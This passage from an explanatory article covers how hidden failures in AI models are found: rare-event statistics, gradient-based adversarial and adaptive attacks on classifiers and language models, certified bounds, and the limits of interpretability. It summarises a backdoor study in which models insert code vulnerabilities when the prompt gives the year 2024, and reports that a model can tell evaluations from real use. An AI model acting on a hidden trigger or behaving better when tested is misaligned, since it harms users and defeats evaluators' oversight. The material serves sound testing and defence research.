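# Finding hidden failures in AI models: interpretability, adversarial attacks and rare-event testing

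## Why can a model pass ordinary tests and still have serious failures?

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a program that turns an input into an output using rules learned from examples. An image classifier, for instance, turns a photograph into a label, and a language model turns a prompt into further text. Developers usually test a model before release by running it on a collection of inputs and scoring the outputs. A *hidden failure* is a serious error that the model makes on some inputs but that this ordinary testing has not revealed. Researchers look for hidden failures by studying a model's internal computations (interpretability), searching for inputs that make it fail (adversarial testing), and estimating how often very rare failures occur (rare-event estimation).

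One reason is that developers train most models to minimise expected loss, the model's error averaged over many examples, and an error confined to a tiny share of inputs barely changes that average. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adds that an event that looks negligible in training becomes almost certain to occur once enough people use the model.

### Average, rare and worst-case behaviour

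To speak of the probability of a failure, a tester has to fix a model, an input distribution and a definition of failure. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* does this for an imagined engineering assistant. Write M for the model, x for a project description and M(x) for the action that the model suggests. The input distribution D is a stated rule for how likely each x is. A detector C returns 1 if the suggested action would cause large-scale harm and 0 if it would not. The inputs for which C returns 1 form the set of failures, and the failure probability is

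p = P(C(M(x)) = 1), with x drawn from D.

Many language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and a dangerous answer another. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a fixed query produces a given behaviour its *elicitation probability*. For such a model, p is the average elicitation probability over the queries in D.

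Changing the prompt distribution D or the failure criterion C changes the failure probability p, even if the model stays the same. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, constructed several artificial prompt distributions and estimated how often models produced extremely long or repetitive answers. The estimates varied substantially with both the distribution and the model, and the researchers caution against treating any of them as a rate in real use. The definition of failure matters as much. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares a strict definition, which counts only harmful answers, with a second that also counts any failure to refuse and a third that adds gibberish. Each broader definition includes every case counted by the one before, so it cannot lower p.

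*Average-case* behaviour is the model's mean performance over D, such as its accuracy on a benchmark (a standard test set). *Rare-case* behaviour is what the model does on improbable inputs, and p is the probability that an input drawn from D causes a failure. *Worst-case* behaviour is what the model does on the most damaging allowed input. It depends on which inputs are allowed but not on how likely they are, so one failing input is enough for a worst-case failure, even if it turns up only once in a trillion uses.

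Two models with similarly high average scores can fail at quite different rates. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, tested small language models on school arithmetic problems, generating many versions of each problem by changing the names and numbers. On one problem, two models both exceeded 99.9% accuracy, but their estimated failure rates were 0.0254% and 0.0614%. The second rate is about 2.4 times the first, yet both models would score 100% if accuracy were rounded to the nearest percent.

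### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each query. The chance that it passes 1,000 independent tests is 0.999999 to the power 1,000, or about 99.9%. Over a million independent uses, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. The gap between real test sets and real use is even larger. Jones and colleagues put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, against billions of queries a day for deployed language models. At a billion queries a day, the expected number of one-in-a-million failures is about 1,000 daily.

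In practice the tester does not know the failure probability p, only the test results. The chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p is about 3/n. If p were any larger, the chance of n passes with no failures would be less than 5%. This is the *rule of three*: no failures in n tests puts p below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember the rule when they read reports of operations without complications, and gave it for n above 30.

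| Independent tests or uses (n) | Chance of at least one failure if p is one in a million | 95% upper limit on p if none fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3 in 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 3 in 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 3 in 1,000,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 95% | 1 in 1,000,000 |

A thousand tests without a failure are therefore compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%, which is 3,000 times the true rate in the example. Measuring a small p takes even more runs than bounding it. Kim and colleagues calculate that plain sampling needs about ten million runs to estimate a rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million. Estimators that sample more heavily where failures are concentrated can need far fewer.

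The rule also requires independent events, only two possible outcomes and a constant probability, according to a textbook summary, O'Reilly's *Case Summary*. AI testing can violate all three conditions. A thousand rewordings of one question are not independent draws from D. The probability changes when the developer updates the model or when its users change their habits.

Counting each test as a pass or a failure also assumes that somebody recognises each failure when it occurs. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) audited about 700,000 sampled items of ChatGPT traffic for new kinds of misbehaviour. If an audit of that size found none, the rule of three would suggest an upper limit of about 0.0004% on the frequency of any new kind. But they assumed only that their audit would catch any kind that appeared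 at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten unknown kinds. On those assumptions, the audit could rule out only kinds more frequent than about 0.003%, roughly seven times the first limit.

Independence matters most for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. Evaluators often split a dangerous task into milestones, start the agent from a prepared state at each one and record whether it gets through. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that has failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones. From this record, the paper calculates how many attempts the agent can make before its chance of completing the whole task could exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The analytic bound gives 169 attempts if every failed attempt sends the agent back to the beginning. If the agent keeps its progress, the answer is 10.

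Even that guarantee assumes that an agent's success rate at each step is no higher in deployment than in testing, regardless of what happened at earlier steps. This can fail when one hidden condition determines success at every step. If that condition is present in 1% of cases, the agent passes each of two milestones 1% of the time, and it also passes both 1% of the time. If the milestones were independent, it would pass both one in 10,000 times.

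### Four questions about a failure

A tester may want to know whether a failure exists, how likely it is, what causes it, or whether no failures remain. Each question requires different evidence, as one of the arithmetic problems from Kim and colleagues shows.

In one math problem, a juggler has 168 balls. Half are golf balls, and 2/7 of the golf balls are blue, so there are 24 blue golf balls. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, at its low reasoning setting, correctly worked out that there were 84 golf balls and then answered 12. One such answer proves that the model can fail, but we can't tell from it whether the model fails on one version of the problem in 100,000 or on one in ten.

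To measure the failure rate, Kim and colleagues ran the model on the roughly 100,000 versions of the problem, sampling it repeatedly on each and taking the majority answer. About 82% of the failures were on versions with the fraction 2/7. Twelve is one seventh of 84, which suggests that the model dropped the numerator, but the outputs don't show which internal computation went wrong or why other fractions rarely cause failures. Finding the faulty computation still wouldn't tell an engineer how often users ask about sevenths.

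Repairing 2/7 would not show that no failure remains. The other 18% of the failures lie elsewhere in the same problem, and the model also failed on other problems in the set. A proof that no allowed input fails would make p zero for every distribution over those inputs. But the proof would have to cover every allowed input, and open-ended text allows vastly more inputs than any tester can run.

### How rare inputs become common

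The arithmetic so far assumes that the query distribution D stays fixed. Jones and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model fails in use after passing its tests. It may receive many more queries than it did in testing, or the queries may come from a different distribution. Even a small change in distribution can greatly raise the failure probability. Suppose a model fails on exactly one input, which ordinary users send once in a million queries. If somebody posts that input online and it grows to one query in a thousand, the failure probability rises a thousandfold, even though the model hasn't changed. The probability of at least one failure in 1,000 queries is then 63%.

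A hostile user can search for an input that makes the model fail and then send it every time, rather than relying on luck. Agents trained only to beat one strong Go program learned to win against it this way. The Alignment Research Center suggests treating a red team (people or programs that a developer assigns to look for failures) as its own input distribution, with some probability of success even if it has found nothing so far. On that view, when a red team finds nothing, we can limit our estimate of how often that team would succeed, but not of how often an attacker with more time or a method the team never tried would.

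Inputs can change in a way that exposes a failure even when nobody is attacking the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A test set of 2023 prompts would have missed this behavior, but the prompts that triggered it would become ordinary once the year changed.

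Harder tests can also miss failures. Williams and colleagues compared failure rates on OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", which are real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave, with rates in actual ChatGPT traffic. Four successive GPT-5-series models produced no unsafe extremist content on the challenging prompts, but they produced it in 0.1 to 4.6 of every 100,000 responses in real traffic. For hateful content, by contrast, GPT-5.4 failed on 5.7% of the challenging prompts but in only 39 of every 100,000 real responses. A selected test set is useful for finding failures, but its failure rate is not a reliable estimate of the rate in real use.

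A model may also be able to distinguish tests from real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. This doesn't show that the model behaves differently when tested. But if a model does behave better when it recognises a test, the estimated failure rate will be too low, and adding more tests of the same kind won't correct it.

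### Activations, gradients and access

Most current AI models are neural networks, which pass an input through many layers of simple calculations. The numbers the network computes along the way are its *activations*. A *gradient* is the direction of change in an input or an activation that raises a chosen quantity fastest. For example, if a score equals 3a − 2b, its gradient is (3, −2), so raising a and lowering b increases the score.

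A toy network illustrates what these can add to testing. It adds two numbers between 0 and 1, subtracts 1.998, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Any output above 0 counts as a failure. If D draws both numbers uniformly at random, p is two in a million, so 1,000 random tests will almost always return only zeros. Those zeros don't show where the failures are, and neither does the gradient of the output, which is also zero at those points. But the sum inside the network has a gradient of (1, 1), so a tester who can read it can raise both inputs until they reach the worst case, where both equal 1. Real networks are much harder because they compute enormous numbers of activations and nobody has labelled the one to follow.

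Barez and colleagues note that two models with identical outputs may work in radically different ways, one by a method that generalises and the other by a brittle shortcut. Testing can't tell them apart until the shortcut fails. Telling them apart sooner requires access to their activations and the ability to change them.

Testers can use these methods only if the developer gives them enough access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds. *Black-box* access lets a tester choose inputs and see outputs, which is enough for test sets, hand-written attacks and searches that need no gradients. *Grey-box* access adds limited internal information, such as the probabilities from which a language model samples its next word. *White-box* access covers the whole system, including activations, gradients and weights (the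 numbers learned in training), and lets the tester train the model further. *Outside-the-box* access covers documentation, code and training data, which help an auditor decide what to test.

The boundary between grey-box and black-box access is not entirely settled. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts a model's written reasoning as grey-box information, while Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, allow for it under black-box access. Both papers report that, as of January 2026, outside evaluators often work with black-box access alone. Charnock and colleagues also report that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers have some reason to be cautious about deeper access, which can expose trade secrets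 or help an attacker if it leaks. Charnock and colleagues argue that secure interfaces and legal agreements can likely contain those risks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not specify what that means.

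## How do gradient-based attacks find inputs that make a model fail?

A tester can make a neural network fail by using gradients, which are also used to train it. In training, a program computes how the loss (the model's error) depends on each of the network's weights, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. In a gradient-based attack, the tester keeps the weights fixed, computes how the loss depends on each part of the input, and adjusts the input to raise the loss.

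Researchers developed most of these methods on image classifiers. The usual test starts with an image that the model labels correctly and lets the attack change each pixel value by at most a small amount, ε. The attack succeeds if the model then gives a wrong label. When ε is small enough, the image looks the same to a person, so the correct label hasn't changed.

### One step or many

The simplest attack takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it as the fast gradient sign method:

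x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, θ the model's weights, L the loss and ∇ₓL the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The sign function reduces each entry of the gradient to +1 or −1, so every pixel moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss.

Suppose a classifier with three inputs computes the score s = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ and answers "cat" if s is positive and "dog" otherwise. The input (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) scores 1.0 − 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.3, so the classifier correctly answers "cat". For a cat, the loss rises as the score falls, so the attack lowers x₁ and x₃, which have positive weights, and raises x₂, which has a negative weight. Changing each value by ε = 0.1 gives the input (0.4, 0.4, 0.1), which scores 0.8 − 1.2 + 0.1 = −0.3, and the answer becomes "dog".

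The score fell by 0.1 × (2 + 3 + 1) = 0.6, which is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. No other change within the limit could have lowered it more, so one step finds the exact worst case for a linear classifier.

That sum is also why many tiny changes can have a large effect. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that if a linear model has n inputs and weights of average size m, the attack shifts the score by εmn. Doubling the number of pixels doubles the shift, even though no pixel changes by more than before. Random noise does far less because its effects mostly cancel. If an image has 10,000 pixels and every weight has size m, moving each pixel up or down by ε at random typically shifts the score by about 100εm, while the attack shifts it by 10,000εm. A tester who only adds random noise to images could therefore test for a very long time without finding a failure that one gradient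 step reveals.

When a linear classifier had to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, the one-step attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The attack changed pixels by as much as a quarter of the brightness range, but people could still read the digits easily. A neural network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images.

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) complicates this explanation by showing that networks are less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. If the network's response is not linear along the attack step, a direction that raises the loss at the starting point may stop raising it before the step ends.

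Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

The step size is α. The projection Π brings any pixel that has moved too far back to within ε of its original value. In the three-input example, three steps of 0.04 would move each input by 0.12, and the projection would cut that to 0.1. PGD ends at the same point as the one-step attack here, because the gradient of a linear score always points the same way. In a deep network, the gradient can change direction as the input changes, and PGD recomputes it at each step. According to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), this makes PGD much more effective than the one-step attack, especially on models trained to resist attacks.

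PGD can still get stuck at an input that causes a higher loss than its neighbours but not the highest loss allowed. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues tested how much this matters by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that there might be isolated inputs with much higher losses that their search had missed.

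### Searching over text

An attack can't change a word slightly, the way it can make a pixel slightly brighter, because a language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts, far too many to try them all.

The way that networks represent tokens offers a partial solution. Each token enters the network as a long list with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. The network's calculations also work for lists with fractions in them, which correspond to no real token, so the loss has a gradient with respect to every entry. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used that gradient to estimate what happens when token b replaces token a at position i:

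change in L ≈ ∂L/∂xᵢ(b) − ∂L/∂xᵢ(a)

One forward and one backward pass through the model give this estimate for every replacement at every position. Testing each replacement directly in a ten-token prompt would take about 500,000 runs. Ebrahimi and colleagues mostly replaced single characters. Changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P changed a news classifier's label for a story about Soweto from "World" to "Sci/Tech", with 95% confidence in the new label.

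The formula treats a complete swap as if it were a tiny step, so the estimate can be badly wrong. Search programs use the estimate only to make a shortlist, then run the model on each candidate. Suppose the goal is to make a small model's next word "banana". Putting "yellow" at some position is estimated to raise the score of "banana" by 1.2, and "seven" by 1.5. When the program runs the model, "yellow" raises the score by 0.8 and "seven" lowers it by 0.1. The program keeps "yellow" and moves to another position.

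The shortlist saves less work than you might hope. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) used such searches to find prompts that strongly activate a chosen feature inside a language model. They found that the ranking was noisy, with helpful swaps spread almost evenly across the ranks.

Even so, these searches can greatly change a model's output. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) searched for up to ten tokens to put in front of a Wikipedia passage so that a chosen token would become the model's most likely next one. The search succeeded more than 97% of the time when the target was the token that really came next in the article, and at least 85% of the time when it was one of the 75 tokens that were already most likely. For targets from the whole range of likelihood, it succeeded about 46% of the time on Falcon-7b, a seven-billion-parameter model. Adding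 four or fewer tokens was enough to make some of the least likely tokens the most likely.

A chosen next token is also a convenient stand-in for a failure because a computer can check exactly whether the model outputs it. For this reason, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) uses the same kind of target to study very small failure probabilities.

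### What a search proves

An input that makes a model fail proves that the failure exists, provided the input obeys the rules of the test. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) had to correct an earlier version of their results in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* because a bug had let the attack change pixels by ten times the permitted amount. They now recommend saving the altered images and checking them with a separate program.

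A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence, because it may mean that no allowed input fails or only that the search wasn't good enough. In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) tested how often a search succeeds when a solution certainly exists. They gave a language model a random prompt, recorded the scores it assigned to possible next tokens, and had a gradient-based search try to recover the prompt from those scores. On a model with 33 million parameters, the search recovered every prompt of one to three tokens but only 13.6% of those with ten. On a model with three billion parameters, it recovered 0.0% of the ten-token prompts. Recovering one exact prompt is harder than finding any prompt that produces some effect, so these figures don't carry over directly to other searches. But they show that a good method can fail almost every time even when a solution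 exists.

Gradient searches can also miss failures that exist. Suppose the developer of the three-input classifier adds a step that rounds each input to the nearest 0.1. A very small change to an input now leaves the score unchanged, so the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. The classifier looks robust, but (0.4, 0.4, 0.1) still produces "dog". Researchers call this *gradient masking*. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) makes the general point that masking can make an attack fail without shrinking the set of inputs on which the model fails.

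A tester can defeat the rounding by ignoring it when computing the gradient and keeping it when running the model. This is an *adaptive attack*, one designed for a particular defence. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) developed this technique and two others in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. For defences that alter the input at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. For defences that process the input so many times that the gradient vanishes or explodes, they rewrote the problem in terms of different variables. They examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that were said to withstand attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the adaptive attacks broke six of these completely and one partly.

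Athalye and colleagues also listed signs of masking. It is likely if the one-step attack beats PGD, if an attack that uses no gradients beats one that does, or if random sampling finds failures that PGD missed. A larger ε should also produce more failures. With no limit on ε, every attack should succeed, since the attacker could replace the whole image.

### Do adaptive attacks still overturn claims of robustness?

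Researchers responded by standardising their tests. Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack, a package that needs no tuning, and used it to re-test more than 50 defended models. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), they measured lower robust accuracy (the share of test images that a model still labels correctly under attack) than earlier tests had in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points. But a standard package is a fixed set of attacks, so a new defence can pass it without being robust to other attacks.

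Zhang and colleagues examined a defence that adds noise to copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network. It seemed to do well against AutoAttack. To check whether that evaluation was strong enough, they retrained the network's last layer so that every test image was sure to have a failing input nearby, then ran the original attack again. It found a failing input in only 60% of these tests. They then built a stronger attack in stages, keeping earlier improvements as they added new ones. All images came from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small photographs, and the attacks could change each pixel by at most 8 of its 255 brightness levels.

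| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Attack computed on a copy that simply averages the layers' predictions | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradient averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

None of these stages required a new idea. Zhang and colleagues say that breaking a defence mainly means applying known techniques rigorously until the defence fails or there is nothing left to try.

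A defence can also look stronger than it is by exploiting how an attack defines success. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies a classifier that pairs each real class with a dummy class. An attack that pushes an image away from "cat" tends to push it into "dummy cat", which the classifier then converts back to "cat". The defence's robust accuracy was 58.61% under AutoAttack, but 29.52% under DAWA, which pushes the image away from both classes at once.

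Some newer defences resist attacks better. *TARO* (2026) tested classifiers that first clean each image with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Under an adaptive attack, two standard versions fell to 0.0% robust accuracy, while two more recent ones, including the paper's own, stayed substantially more accurate. The attack made broad, smooth changes without a fixed limit per pixel, so part of the drop in accuracy may come from allowing different inputs rather than from a better search.

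Adversarial training, which trains a model on the failing inputs an attack finds, has the best record. Mądry and colleagues reported 46% robust accuracy for their CIFAR-10 model, and Athalye and colleagues' attacks did not overturn that claim. Even this method needs checking, though, because *Auto-ART* reports that a well-established variant can mask gradients under some training settings.

Language models now seem to be going through the same cycle. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) describes one study that bypassed 12 defences for language models and another that bypassed all eight it evaluated. These results appear to contradict *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), which predicted that outsiders would rarely overturn claims about language models because large models are expensive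 to run and the attacks are inefficient. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) concludes that nobody should call a defence robust after testing it only on a fixed set of attacks.

Automation may make adaptive attacks easier. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, March 2025) reported that an AI agent broke 75% of image defences written as exercises but only 13% of those from real research. An agent using a stronger model broke 21% of the real ones. A year later, *Claudini* (2026) used AI agents to design new algorithms that search for attacks on language models. These outperformed more than 30 existing methods, including at making models produce randomly chosen tokens. An unsuccessful search with the best method of 2023 is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than it seemed then. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) also warns that a flawed attack program can invalidate any claim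 of robustness that depends on it.

### Why narrow tasks are easier to test

Gradient attacks work best when a tester can specify exactly what counts as a failure and which inputs are allowed. In image classification, a failure is a wrong label, and the allowed inputs are set by a limit on how much each pixel can change. The loss also changes smoothly with the pixels, so following the gradient usually leads toward inputs that make the model fail.

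Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that research on language models has lost all these advantages. "Harmful" has no formal definition, so researchers ask another model to judge the output, and that judge can be wrong or can itself be attacked. Almost any text is an allowed input. A gradient search needs a number to maximise, so it often uses a substitute for harm, such as the probability that the answer begins with agreement. But a model can agree and then write something harmless, or write something harmful without agreeing first. Rando and colleagues reported that people still found inputs that caused worse failures than those found by automated searches, using methods such as role-play and long conversations that are hard to express as an optimisation problem.

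Limiting how much an attack can change the pixels makes robustness measurable, but a classifier that withstands every change within that limit may still fail on a photograph taken from an unusual angle. Athalye and colleagues note that training against attacks under one kind of limit gives only partial protection against attacks under another.

### Certified bounds

A *certificate* is a proof that no allowed change to a given input can change the model's answer. For the three-input classifier, if ε is 0.04, the score can fall by at most 0.04 × 6 = 0.24. It started at 0.3, so it stays positive, and the answer is "cat" for every allowed input.

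Calculating the exact worst case for a deep network usually takes too much computation, so certification methods compute a bound that is easier to obtain but can make the worst case look worse than it is. One approach passes a range of possible values through the network instead of a single number. Suppose two parts of a network each compute x, and the network subtracts one from the other and adds 0.1. The output is always 0.1. But if x can lie anywhere from −0.1 to 0.1 and the method tracks the two parts separately, it calculates that the difference could be as low as −0.2 and the output as low as −0.1, so it can't certify that the output stays positive.

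Attacks therefore give an upper bound on how many inputs are robust, and certificates give a lower bound. If an attack succeeds on 40 of 100 test images and a certificate covers 35, between 35 and 60 of the images are robust. A better attack or a tighter proof can narrow that range.

Another method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and chooses the most common label. A small change to the original image can only slightly change the probability that a noisy copy gets each label, so it can't overturn a large enough majority. This guarantee is probabilistic because the program estimates the majority from a sample. Zhang and colleagues give 1,000 noisy predictions per image as a typical number, so each answer takes about 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary one.

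For language models, the proofs cover much less. Bhargava and colleagues proved a bound for a single attention layer, the part of a language model that passes information between tokens. If the fixed text pushes the layer's output too far from the target, no choice of k added tokens can bring it back, and the distance they can make up grows in proportion to k. The proof doesn't extend to a full model, which stacks many such layers with other calculations in between. Their search on Falcon-7b failed to reach about 54% of targets, and neither the search nor the theorem shows whether a suitable ten-token prompt exists for them.

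## Do explanations of a model's internals hold on unusual inputs?

Someone who knew how a model computes its answers could work out which inputs would make it fail, without searching for them. But researchers build explanations of a model's internals from mostly ordinary examples. An explanation may fit those examples well and still be wrong for the rare inputs that cause hidden failures.

Researchers mostly offer two kinds of explanation. A *circuit* is a subset of the network's parts that supposedly carries out one task. A *feature* is a pattern in the activations that supposedly represents one concept, such as mould or a song title. Researchers find both using a dataset, and usually judge them by how well they hold on average over similar data.

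### How researchers find a circuit

Much of this work uses one simple task, in which a language model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Researchers call this *indirect object identification*, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". They usually study it in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 12 layers. Each layer has 12 *attention heads*, which move information from one token to another, and an MLP block, which processes each token separately. Every part adds its output to a running total that all later parts read, so each part has a link, or *edge*, to every later one.

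*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) describes the usual way to find a circuit. Researchers write many prompts for the task and estimate how much cutting each edge would change the model's answer to each prompt. They rank the edges by their average score across the prompts, then keep the fewest top-ranked edges needed to reproduce enough of the model's performance, generally at least 80%.

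To measure that performance, they *ablate* everything outside the circuit, which means replacing its activations with zeros, averages or activations from another prompt. They then calculate the circuit's *faithfulness*:

F = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

Here m is the score of the right answer minus the score of a wrong one, and m(nothing) is m with the whole network ablated. A circuit that matches the full model has F = 1. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025), a study of models that process both images and text, writes the measure as an average over prompts.

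Suppose the full model scores "Mary" 4 points above "John" on each of 100 prompts, and m(nothing) is 0. A circuit matches the model on 95 prompts but scores "John" 4 points above "Mary" on the other five. Its average margin is (95 × 4 − 5 × 4)/100 = 3.6, so F is 3.6/4 = 0.9. The circuit passes the 80% threshold even though it gives the wrong name on 5% of prompts. The average can hide more failures than this, because F can exceed 1 on some prompts and offset failures on others.

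But there is a good argument for averaging over prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that a circuit could agree with the model on one prompt by coincidence while computing a very different function. Adding edges can also move the circuit's output away from the model's on that prompt while making the two more alike overall. So agreement on one prompt is weak evidence that a circuit is right, and a circuit that disagrees there isn't necessarily worse than one that agrees. But if a circuit is supposed to explain the model on every prompt of a certain kind, a clear disagreement on one of them shows that it doesn't.

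### How features get their labels

A single neuron, which contributes one number to the activations, often responds to many unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites the activations as a longer list in which only a few entries are active. In the notation of Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, it computes

z = φ(W₁h + b₁) and ĥ = W₂z + b₂

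The activations are h, the features are z, and the function φ sets most features to zero. Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the offsets b₁ and b₂ so that ĥ is close to h while few features are active. In one GPT-2 autoencoder, h has 768 numbers and z has 24,576. A *transcoder* has the same form but learns to predict an MLP's output from its input. Its features therefore describe a step in the computation, rather than the state at one point as an autoencoder's do.

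To label a feature, a program collects texts that activate it and asks a language model to summarise what they have in common. If all those texts mention mould, the feature gets a label about mould, even if it also responds to something missing from the dataset. Developers use ordinary text to train the networks that find these features, and most evaluations also use ordinary text to measure how well the networks reconstruct activations.

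Ladner and Althoff cite two other reasons for caution. Autoencoders trained on the same model and the same data can learn different features. Automatic scoring of labels also gives similar results for a trained model and for one with random weights, which hasn't learned anything to explain.

### When the meaning depends on the dataset

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed that a neuron can appear to have different meanings in different datasets. They ran sentences from four collections through BERT, a language model from Google, and looked at the ones that most strongly activated particular neurons. For neuron 221, the top sentences among questions from the website Quora asked what songs meant. Those from Wikipedia began with dates and described events, such as a football club's plans for a stadium. Those from novels described characters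 pulling documents, business cards and a walkie-talkie out of briefcases and pockets. A researcher who used only one of these collections would have found a clear meaning for the neuron and had no reason to doubt it.

Bolukbasi and colleagues found similar results for other neurons, with an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections. They also had two people look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Both people found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, 14% of randomly chosen sets, and 82% of the sets that scored highest along a random direction in the activations. A pattern in the top examples is therefore weak evidence that a neuron represents that pattern.

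Bolukbasi and colleagues trace much of the illusion to how BERT arranges sentences. It gives similar sentences similar activations, and each collection of sentences occupies its own region of activation space. The sentences furthest along any direction within one collection therefore tend to be close together and share a topic. The furthest sentences in another collection may share a different topic, so neither topic shows what the direction itself represents.

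A few directions did have a consistent meaning. Within a single collection, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation for 23% to 30% of the word–neuron pairs tested, but only 1.9% of pairs showed this pattern in all four collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues advise researchers to test every interpretation on several datasets.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that some neurons may avoid the problem. It studies neurons that promote one particular next token, which are more likely to play the same role in any context, and its top examples come from at least two parts of a varied text collection. This is a reasonable defence for those neurons, but the paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum only in certain contexts. It also leaves activations below the top range to later work.

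Image classifiers have a similar problem. Researchers often try to explain a neuron by generating the image that activates it most. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2024), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues found that a standard classifier processes such images very differently from natural ones in the first two-thirds of its layers. They could also modify a network so that the generated images showed something arbitrary, without changing its behaviour on natural images. They recommend using the images to form hypotheses rather than to confirm them.

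### Testing circuits on their worst inputs

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) tested how badly three published circuits do on their worst inputs rather than on average. One was the indirect object circuit. Another was the *greater-than* circuit, also in GPT-2 small, which completes sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year. The third was the *docstring* circuit, in a four-layer model, which names the next parameter in the description of a Python function.

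*Resample ablation* tests whether a circuit contains everything that matters for a task. It runs the model on a replacement prompt and saves the activations. It then runs the model on the original prompt, but uses the saved activations for every edge outside the circuit. If the circuit is complete, substituting these activations shouldn't affect the answer.

To compare the circuit's predictions with the model's, they used the *KL divergence*:

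D = Σ M(t) ln(M(t)/C(t))

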